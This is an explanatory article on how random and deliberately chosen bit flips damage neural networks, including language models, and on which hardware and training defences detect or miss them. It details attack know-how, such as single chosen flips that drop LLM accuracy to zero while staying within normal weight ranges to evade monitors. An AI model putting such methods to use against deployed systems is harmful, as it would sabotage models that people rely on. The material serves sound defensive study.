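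Mixture-of-experts models are less sensitive to random weight errors because they use only some of their weights for each question. On BoolQ, a weight error that occurred while the model read the question lowered the score of an ordinary model from Microsoft's Phi family by 2.3 points, and that of a mixture-of-experts model from the same family by 1.5 points. But Huang and colleagues found that even one error in the router, the part that chooses the experts, could do severe damage. A random flip rarely hits the router, which holds less than 0.1% of the weights, but an attacker could target it.

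#### One bit in sixteen

Nearly all the average damage may come from a single bit position. Huang and colleagues also flipped each bit of the activations separately while the model read the question. The ordinary Phi model scored 84.0% on BoolQ without errors, but only 62.8% after flips in the top exponent bit, a loss of 21.2 points. A random flip hits that bit one time in 16, so this bit alone would lower the average score by

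$$\frac{21.2}{16} \approx 1.3 \text{ points}.$$

The measured loss from random activation errors at this stage was also 1.3 points, so the other 15 bits would account for almost none of it. The agreement may be partly luck, because the results for individual bits must be quite noisy. Scores for the other bits ranged from 80.5% to 92.9%, and a random error shouldn't raise accuracy by 9 points.

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they injected errors closer to the hardware. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, they flipped bits in the inputs to individual GPU instructions while six small language models were running. One random flip caused a crash or changed the output in 21.7% of runs. Most of these were crashes, because some instructions calculate memory addresses rather than the model's numbers, and a wrong address can stop the program.

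Silent errors were much rarer. Chai and colleagues report 200 from 3,000 runs on each of six models, which is about 1% if 200 is the total for all six. Flips in the top exponent bit of a 32-bit value caused silent errors about 24% of the time in the GPT-2 and Llama models, compared with less than 1% for flips in the lowest bits. They count any change in the output text as a silent error, so the answer may still have been good in some of these cases.

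### How the number format changes the odds

Take a weight stored in bfloat16. One of its 16 bits is the top exponent bit, so a random flip hits that bit with probability $1/16$, or 6.25%. For a weight smaller than 2 in size, as nearly all are, the flip multiplies the weight by $2^{128}$. The chance that at least one of $k$ random flips in the model's weights hits a top exponent bit is

$$1 - \left(\frac{15}{16}\right)^k,$$

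which is 48% for 10 flips and 99.8% for 100. Not every hit ruins the model, but a bfloat16 model that has received 100 random flips almost certainly has at least one enormous weight.

An 8-bit integer weight has no exponent. The computer stores a whole number and multiplies it by a scale $\Delta$ that all the weights in a layer share. With bits $b_7$ down to $b_0$, the weight is

$$w = \Delta\left(-128\,b_7 + \sum_{i=0}^{6} 2^i b_i\right).$$

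If the stored number is 20, its bits are 00010100. Flipping the top bit gives 10010100, which stands for −108. The weight is now badly wrong but not enormous. In the version that Rakin and colleagues used, $\Delta$ is set so that the largest weight in the layer is $127\Delta$, so a flipped weight is at most about as large as the largest one already there.

| Format | Chance that a random flip hits the top exponent bit | What flipping the top exponent bit does to a weight of 0.5 |
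|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 3.1% | multiplies it by 2¹²⁸ |
| bfloat16 | 6.25% | multiplies it by 2¹²⁸ |
| FP16 | 6.25% | multiplies it by 65,536 |
| 8-bit integer | none, because it has no exponent | not applicable |

Huang and colleagues rank the formats by how well a model recovers from an error. Integers come first, followed by FP16, 32-bit floating point and bfloat16. We would expect this order from the table if the size of the error matters most. Bfloat16 and 32-bit floating point both have eight exponent bits, but bfloat16 does worse because those bits make up half of its total, compared with a quarter in the 32-bit format.

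### Chosen flips in image classifiers

Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, measured how many of a model's weights have at least one bit that does damage when flipped. They tested 19 image classifiers with 32-bit floating-point weights and counted a flip as damaging if the model lost more than a tenth of its accuracy. In most of the models, 40% to 50% of the weights had a damaging bit. They tested every flip in the smaller models, but only the top exponent bit of 20,000 randomly chosen weights in the largest ones.

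Their figures for VGG16, a classifier with 138 million weights, make it possible to separate the value of choosing the bit position from the value of choosing the weight:

| What the attacker can choose | Chance that one flip is damaging |
|---|---|
| nothing | 1.3% |
| the bit position, but not the weight | 42% |
| both the bit position and the weight | 100% |

The 1.3% is an estimate, calculated by dividing the 42% by 32. This assumes that only the top exponent bit of each weight can do damage, so the true figure may be slightly higher. Choosing the bit position makes a flip 32 times as likely to do damage. Choosing the weight as well multiplies that likelihood by only another 2.4, so an attacker needs to know very little about a model in this format.

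When Hong and colleagues counted damaging flips by direction, every one changed a 0 to a 1. A flip in the other direction can only shrink a weight toward zero, and losing one ordinary weight rarely matters. About half of the weights have no damaging bit, mainly because they are negative. A negative weight that becomes enormous usually produces an enormous negative number, and many of these networks replace negative numbers with zero before the next layer. When Hong and colleagues used a version that lets negative numbers through, 99% of the weights had a damaging bit.

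#### Why 100 random flips did so little

Rakin and colleagues reduced a classifier's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1% by flipping 13 chosen bits, while 100 random flips reduced it by only 0.6 points. The classifier had 8-bit integer weights, a format the team picked because floating-point models were too easy to break. In their tests, flipping the top exponent bit of one randomly selected weight made the floating-point version of the same classifier useless.

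A hundred random flips would be far more dangerous in Hong and colleagues' VGG16, which has floating-point weights, than in a model with integer weights. If each flip independently has a 1.3% chance of doing damage, the chance that 100 flips do damage is about 73%. The often-quoted contrast between 13 chosen flips and 100 random ones therefore holds for integer weights but can't be assumed for floating-point ones.

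Hong and colleagues also tested an 8-bit version of LeNet-5, a tiny network that reads handwritten digits. None of its weights had a damaging bit, compared with 49% in the 32-bit version. The result is strong for LeNet-5 because they checked every bit, but the 13 flips in the larger classifier show that several flips together can still ruin a model with integer weights.

#### Flips in real GPU memory

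Hong and colleagues simulated their flips, but in *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) used Rowhammer to cause real ones in the memory of an Nvidia A6000 GPU with ECC switched off. They tested four of these flips on five image classifiers with FP16 weights. Two of the four hit the top exponent bit of a weight, and either one could reduce average accuracy from 71% to about 0.1%. The other two hit fraction bits and never lowered any model's accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points.

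Lin and colleagues moved the model to 50 random positions in memory, so that each flip hit a different weight every time, and reported the worst result, so this isn't quite a comparison of random and chosen flips. But far fewer attempts were usually enough. With one of the top-exponent flips, accuracy fell by an average of 20% of its original value after two attempts and by over 99% after eight.

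An attacker can flip only some of the bits in memory. Lin and colleagues found only eight flips in the parts they tested, and none of them hit the top exponent bit of a 32-bit number, so the attack had little effect on 32-bit models. *GPUThor* (2026) has since reported up to 23,500 times as many flips as earlier attacks on GPUs, so attackers are now less limited.

### Chosen flips in language models

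A single chosen bit flip can disable a language model, even though language models have hundreds of times as many weights as most image classifiers. In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) attacked seven language models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. With weights stored in bfloat16, one chosen flip reduced every model's accuracy to 0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Random guessing would score 25%, so the models had evidently stopped giving usable answers.

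To make the changes harder to notice, the attack used only flips that kept each weight within the range of the other weights in its layer, which normally rules out flipping the top exponent bit. The damage came from a few weights that matter far more than the rest, whereas in VGG16 it came mainly from the position of the flipped bit.

Guo and colleagues found between 8 and 53 such bits per bfloat16 model on MMLU. Llama 3.1-8B had 52 among its roughly 128 billion bits, so a random flip would hit one of them about once in 2.5 billion attempts. The real number of dangerous bits is probably higher, because the search tested only the most promising candidates and skipped every flip that would produce an unusually large weight. The scores come from only 100 questions and the best of three attempts, but chance can't explain a fall from about 70% to zero.

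Integer weights made the attack harder but didn't prevent it. Guo and colleagues tried 14 combinations of model and test with 8-bit weights, and one flip was enough in 11 of them. In the other three, accuracy was lowest after three to seven flips (five for Gemma 3-12B on MMLU). But models described as 8-bit usually keep some of their smaller parts in a 16-bit format. When the attack could also flip bits in those parts, one flip was enough in all 14.

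The shared scale, $\Delta$, may explain why LeNet-5 had no damaging bits when these far larger 8-bit models did. If a layer has a few very large weights, $\Delta$ is large too, and flipping the top bit of a small weight makes it about as large as those weights. Another possible reason is that language models have many more layers, so an error has more opportunities to spread. These studies did not test the two explanations against each other.

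#### How rarely chance finds such a bit

*Rotated Robustness* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often random bit flips break an integer model. It describes 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model with 8-bit weights. Each trial flipped a random 0.03% or so of the bits in the model's main weight matrices, which is roughly 200,000 bits. Perplexity stayed close to normal in most trials, but it rose above 100 in 26 trials (5.2%) and reached 6,442 in the worst one.

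Some of those failures came down to a single bit, which was enough to ruin the model when flipped alone. If we assume that they all did, we can estimate how many such bits there are. A trial that flips a share of 0.0003 of all bits misses all $n$ of the fatal ones with probability $(1-0.0003)^n$, so

$$1 - (1-0.0003)^n = 0.052, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad n \approx 180.$$

That is 180 out of about 680 million bits, or about one in 4 million. The count of 180 would be lower if some of the failures needed several flips together. Either way, a model can usually withstand 200,000 random flips and still have bits that would each ruin it if flipped alone.

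Researchers know much less about flips that do moderate damage. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) notes that earlier work on single flips focused on the most damaging bit. Some milder flips make a model often produce blank spaces and empty lines, which an accuracy test alone may not reveal.

### Flips that work together

Random flips seem to do their damage separately. In Jiao and colleagues' recommendation model, one flip in the final layers had a 0.4% chance of spoiling a prediction. If 128 flips acted independently, at least one would do so with probability

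$$1 - 0.996^{128} \approx 40\%,$$

which is what they measured. The same calculation works for Chai and colleagues' language models, where a single flip caused a crash or a changed output 21.7% of the time. Eight independent flips should do so in about 86% of runs, and the measured figure was 85.6%. More random flips are more dangerous mainly because they offer more chances of hitting a sensitive bit.

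Huang and colleagues found something similar with two random flips in the same weight. Across all 13 tasks, the ordinary Phi model scored 65.5% without errors, 64.0% after one flip and 61.9% after two. The second flip lowered the score only slightly more than the first.

An attacker can choose flips that compound one another's damage. Rakin and colleagues selected each flip after measuring the effect of the previous ones, so later flips added to the existing damage. There are about $6 \times 10^{93}$ ways to choose 13 bits out of 93 million, so random flips have almost no chance of producing any particular set.

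Many different sets of bit flips can evidently ruin the same model. Rakin and colleagues attacked a small 8-bit classifier five times, using different sample images to guide each search, and needed between 7 and 17 flips each time. Such sets are still so rare among all possible sets that random flips almost never produce one.

### What random tests can't rule out

Suppose a laboratory flips one random bit in a model, tests it, restores the bit and repeats this a million times without a single failure. By the same rule that gives the length of a test for faulty chips, the laboratory can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 flips in a million are fatal. For a bfloat16 model with 8 billion weights, that still leaves room for

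$$128 \text{ billion} \times \frac{3}{1{,}000{,}000} = 384{,}000$$

fatal bits. An attacker needs only one of them, if the memory allows that bit to flip.

Random testing would take far too long to find the flips that Guo and colleagues found in tens of minutes. A tester would need about 7.4 billion trials to have a 95% chance of hitting one of the 52 bits they identified in Llama 3.1-8B. At one second per trial, that would take more than 230 years.

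For accidental errors, the average damage per flip is the right measure. If one flip in 4 million is fatal and stray flips are rare, an operator can reasonably accept the risk. But this estimate holds only if real errors are spread as evenly as the simulated ones, so it doesn't apply to errors from a defective chip, which are spread less evenly.

We can infer much more about attacks from a model's poor tolerance of random flips than from good tolerance. If random flips often ruin a model, an attacker can succeed without knowing anything about it. Hong and colleagues simulated this for the 32-bit VGG16, using records of which bits flip in 12 real memory setups. Their attacker had no control over where in the program's memory the flips landed and could make up to 300 attempts per run. On average, 15.6 out of 25 runs seriously damaged the model, and only 6 of the 300 runs crashed the program.

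## Would defences against faulty chips stop an attacker?

Some defences against faulty chips would stop an attacker, depending on what the attacker changes. Most check whether a GPU computed correctly from the numbers it received. An attacker who flips bits in stored weights changes those numbers, so a healthy GPU passes the check while using the wrong weights. Many defences also rely on errors being rare and unrelated, but deliberate changes may be frequent or related.

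### Error-correcting memory

ECC defends better against Rowhammer attacks than against natural faults, because Rowhammer flips bits in memory, while most of ByteDance's silent errors came from arithmetic. The GPUHammer experiments had ECC switched off.

Common codes can miss three or more flips in one group, so they work well only when such clusters are rare. They are very rare when flips are random. If 1,000 random flips hit 128 billion bits protected in groups of 64, the chance that any three share a group is about one in 24 billion. But that calculation assumes the flips are independent, and Rowhammer's may cluster because it disturbs particular places in memory.

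ECC also doesn't protect against someone who can write to memory in the normal way, because the hardware recomputes the extra bits for whatever a program stores, including a wrong weight.

### Repeating a computation

Running an operation twice can expose an arithmetic error, but not a weight that was wrong before the first run. TrainSDC, for example, computes queries and keys twice from the same stored weights, and Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude errors in stored data from their fault model. When AEGIS repeats a suspicious multiplication, it also reads the weights still in GPU memory.

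Checksums have the same gap. In the earlier example, a flipped bit in the product of two matrices turned a 22 into 86, and the row added up to 105 instead of the expected 41. Suppose that the flip is in the weights instead, and turns the 8 in $B$ into 40:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&40\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&86\\43&178\end{pmatrix}.$$

The same wrong 86 appears, but the rows of $B$ now add up to 11 and 47. The expected sum for the first row is therefore $1\times11+2\times47=105$, and the check passes.

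A change between the two runs does cause a mismatch, which is how AEGIS caught the GPU memory fault that ECC had missed. From the next step on, though, both runs would use the altered weight.

Monitors that look for unusual numbers depend on harmful errors being large. Harmful accidental errors often are, but the attack by Guo and colleagues ruined language models while keeping every weight within the normal range for its layer.

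### Comparing copies of the model

If each replica holds a full copy of the weights, comparing the copies detects a weight altered in only one of them, whatever the cause. It does not detect a change that reached every copy, for example through a checkpoint that they all loaded.

SDCHunter, which compares twin replicas during a replay, depends on similar conditions. Zheng and colleagues assume that at least one replica stays healthy during the diagnosis. Several can be faulty as long as they don't all produce the same wrong result. If they do, comparison can't diagnose the fault, and engineers have to use known-good machines and the vendor's diagnostics instead.

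These assumptions are reasonable for accidents. If one GPU in a thousand is defective and the defects are independent, both GPUs in a pair are defective only one time in a million, and they would still have to make the same mistake. But a single altered checkpoint or program can affect both GPUs at once, so their errors are no longer independent and the probabilities can't be multiplied.

Someone who wants to alter a model unnoticed would also try to avoid the visible problems that trigger SDCHunter's search.

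#### Fingerprints

TrainSDC's fingerprint has 128 bits, so an accidental error that changed it to a random value would have about a 1 in $3\times10^{38}$ chance of producing a match. But TrainSDC builds both halves with XOR, which is fast and has a simple structure. SDCHunter's hash also has a convenient structure. It is associative, so the program can combine the hashes of separate pieces.

None of these systems is claimed to resist an attacker who deliberately looks for two tensors with the same fingerprint. A cryptographic hash is designed to make such pairs infeasible to find, even for someone who knows how the hash works.

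A cryptographic hash is most useful for a finished model, because the model's weights should never change. An operator can compute the hash when training ends, store it where an attacker can't replace it, and check the weights in memory against it from time to time. During training the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed value to check them against. The operator would have to hash each checkpoint as the program saves it, and the hash would show only that the file hadn't changed since then, not that the weights were correct when saved.

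### Treating a faulty machine as malicious

In distributed computing, a machine with a Byzantine fault may do anything, including send plausible but false results. A Byzantine-fault-tolerant system keeps working as long as few enough machines are faulty. This tolerance doesn't depend on why a machine is faulty, so it covers both defects and attacks.

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to the gradients that workers (here, the replicas) send to a central server. It assumes that malicious workers have access to the other workers' gradients and can cooperate. A single malicious worker can defeat ordinary averaging, because it can offset all the other gradients and set the average to any value. Gradient clipping would limit the size of the average but not correct its direction.

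#### How Krum works

Their alternative, Krum, picks one worker's gradient instead of averaging. With $n$ workers, of which at most $f$ are malicious, it gives each gradient $g_i$ the score

$$s(i)=\sum_{j\in N_i}\lVert g_i-g_j\rVert^2,$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ gradients closest to $g_i$. The server uses the gradient with the lowest score.

Suppose two of seven workers are malicious and each gradient is a single number. The honest workers send 8, 9, 10, 12 and 13, and the malicious ones both send −100. The average is about −21, which would move the weight the wrong way. Krum scores each number by adding up its squared distances to its three nearest neighbours, then picks the number with the lowest score. Here that is 10, which scores $1^2+2^2+2^2=9$. Each −100 matches the other exactly, but its next two neighbours are honest values far away, so it scores $0^2+108^2+109^2\approx23{,}500$.

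#### The guarantee and its price

Let $g$ be the true gradient and $\tau$ the typical distance of an honest worker's gradient from it. Blanchard and colleagues prove that Krum's output points, on average, less than 90 degrees away from $g$ if $2f+2<n$ and

$$\tau\sqrt{2\left(n-f+\frac{f(n-f-2)+f^2(n-f-1)}{n-2f-2}\right)}<\lVert g\rVert.$$

The condition on $\tau$ is severe. With 1,000 workers and one malicious, the square root is about 45, so each honest gradient has to be within roughly 2% of the true one. If individual gradients were that accurate, there would be little reason to average a thousand of them. Larger batches help, but halving the noise takes four times as much data per worker. (The proof needs this condition, but Krum might still work without it in practice.)

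Krum also takes far more computation than averaging. For a model with 8 billion weights, comparing every pair of 1,000 gradients requires computing about $4\times10^{15}$ squared differences per step, about 500 times as many operations as adding the gradients. The server has to receive 16 terabytes of 16-bit gradients and then discards all but one of them.

A variant called MultiKrum averages the $m$ gradients with the lowest scores, so it wastes less of the honest workers' effort. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, give the first proof that it is robust. They measure how far a rule's output can be from the honest workers' average in the worst case, as a squared distance divided by the variance of the honest gradients. For 100 workers, 10 of them malicious, their formulas give these bounds:

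| Rule | Worst-case error is at least | Worst-case error is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Any robust rule | 0.125 | depends on the rule |
| MultiKrum, averaging 90 gradients | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| Krum | 1.2 | 6.6 |

The first row applies to every possible rule. Honest gradients differ because the workers train on different data, so no rule can always tell an unusual honest gradient from a malicious one. An attacker therefore always has some influence.

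#### Objections to Krum

*Fall of Empires* (2019) proves that, under certain conditions, malicious workers who know the honest gradients can make Krum's output point the wrong way on average. Krum's original proof still holds, because these cases must violate its condition on noise. But noisy gradients are normal in training, so the result matters in practice.

Distance is also a crude measure in a model with billions of weights, because a small overall distance can hide a very large error in a single entry, as with the gradient errors on Node 11. According to Bareilles and colleagues, having so many dimensions makes malicious updates hard to identify and gives attackers many options.

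Krum also covers only the gradients that workers send. Blanchard and colleagues assume a reliable server, so their guarantee does not cover a weight altered on the server after the gradients arrive. It does not cover changes to a finished model either, because a finished model receives no gradients.

### When accidents expose private keys

In cryptography, natural computing errors have had the same result as an attack. A web server proves its identity by signing a message with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. In RSA, a widely used signature method, the public key contains the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key.

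To save time, most RSA programs do the calculation separately for each prime and combine the two results. Take the primes 5 and 11, whose product is 55, and a public exponent of 3. The correct signature for the message 2 is 18, because $18^3$ leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 55. The program gets 18 by combining a 3 (the remainder for the prime 5) with a 7 (the remainder for 11). If one bit flips and the 7 becomes a 3, the signature comes out as 3. Now anyone can compute

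$$3^3-2=25,$$

which shares the factor 5 with 55. That one wrong signature has revealed a secret prime. Real primes have hundreds of digits, but a computer can still find the common factor quickly.

Researchers have known about this weakness since the 1990s and have mostly studied it by causing faults on purpose. In *Open to a fault*, Sullivan, Sippe and colleagues (2022) instead looked for faults that occurred by themselves. They recorded connections that used TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, on two university networks. Of 2.7 billion server signatures, nearly 2,000 were invalid, or about one in 1.4 million. Some of these revealed three private keys belonging to the Chinese technology company Baidu. Those keys had secured more than a million of the recorded connections. Scans of servers across the internet, some dating back to 2015, yielded another 127 keys.

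*Passive SSH Key Compromise via Lattices* (Ryan, He and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines. Experts had thought SSH was safe from someone who only listens, because part of the signed message is secret. Among about 5.2 billion SSH records, the researchers found over 590,000 invalid RSA signatures. More than 4,900 of these revealed a private key, for a total of 189 different keys.

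The eavesdropping left no trace on either machine because nobody had to cause a fault or break into a server. Accidental faults were enough, since an error almost anywhere in one half of the calculation reveals the key. Most errors in an AI model's weights are much less useful to an attacker.

The remedy is to verify each signature before sending it, which Ryan and colleagues describe as simple and effective. This works equally well against accidents and attacks because the public key provides an exact test of the signature. Comparing a finished model's hash with a trusted one is a similar test. During training, however, the only exact test of whether a weight has the right value is to repeat the training that produced it.

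### Telling sabotage from an accident

It can be impossible to find out afterwards why a bit changed. Sullivan and colleagues cite a court case over unintended acceleration in Toyota cars, in which an expert witness testified in 2013 that one flipped bit could stop the task that monitored the throttle. Nobody established whether the memory corruption came from software, cosmic rays or faulty hardware.

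In AI training, engineers can at least repeat the computation. The table shows how well some common observations fit each explanation:

| Observation | Defective GPU | Software bug | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The error follows one GPU from job to job | typical | unlikely | possible if someone controls that machine |
| Any GPU gives the same wrong result with the same code and data | very unlikely | typical | possible if someone altered the code or data |
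| The error occurs only with some inputs | common | common | possible |
| The error never recurs | possible | possible | possible |
| The changed bits are among the few that do most damage | very unlikely | very unlikely | expected |

Errors that recur on one device are the best evidence of a defect. Lei and colleagues could reproduce all 18 AEGIS incidents on the GPUs where they had occurred. This evidence isn't conclusive, because malicious software on a single machine would also keep causing errors there. Moving the GPU to another machine with freshly installed software would help distinguish the two explanations.

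An error that doesn't recur is harder to interpret because it could come from a particle strike, an intermittent defect or a single deliberate flip. One-off errors seem uncommon from ByteDance's record, but it covers only 18 incidents, so they could still make up as much as 15% of the total.

Errors that appear only with certain inputs are weak evidence of a hardware defect, because software bugs may also affect only certain data. The evidence is stronger when engineers can trace the errors to a physical part, as they did with execution unit 94.

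The timing of errors can help rule out a software bug. Zheng and colleagues took the shifting loss spikes at ByteDance as a sign of faulty hardware, because a bug would typically recur at the same point. But some bugs depend on which GPU thread finishes first, so their timing varies too. Deterministic training removes much of that variation.

#### A bug that looked like a faulty chip

According to Lei and colleagues, the software bug that set off AEGIS on healthy hardware occurred when the training framework read invalid input data, which made a GPU program write outside its own area of memory. This changed numbers that another computation needed before AEGIS compared that computation's original and recomputed results, so the two didn't match.

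Lei and colleagues classify this as a "software-induced SDC", although the GPU did what the program instructed. AEGIS can detect that two results differ, but it can't identify the cause, and an attacker who deliberately overwrote the same memory could have triggered the same alarm. The alarm can therefore help detect software bugs and attacks as well as faulty chips, as long as engineers investigate the cause instead of simply replacing the GPU.

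#### Which bits changed

The best evidence of sabotage would be which bits had flipped. A random flip has only about a 1 in 2.5 billion chance of hitting one of the 52 fatal bits that Guo and colleagues found in Llama 3.1-8B, so it would be very suspicious if one of those bits were the only thing that had changed in the model. A flipped top exponent bit would be much weaker evidence, even if it did just as much damage, because one in 16 random flips hits that position in bfloat16.

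Getting this evidence requires a trusted copy of the weights. Engineers can compare every bit of a finished model with that copy. For a model still in training, they would have to start from the last trustworthy checkpoint, repeat the later steps on healthy hardware, and compare the results.

ECC's error counts may also help detect an attack, although they did not reveal ByteDance's defective GPUs. Someone trying to flip bits in protected memory would probably cause many flips that ECC repaired or detected, so a sudden rise in one machine's count would be worth investigating, though failing memory can also cause such a rise.

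Both ByteDance studies attribute their confirmed silent errors to defective hardware, so they contain no example of sabotage for testing these signs. Since perhaps one chip in a thousand is defective, a defect is the more likely explanation for an isolated error unless there is other evidence. If the cause is a defect, replacing the GPU and going back to a clean checkpoint solves the problem. An intruder, however, could alter the new machine too, and may already have altered the checkpoint.
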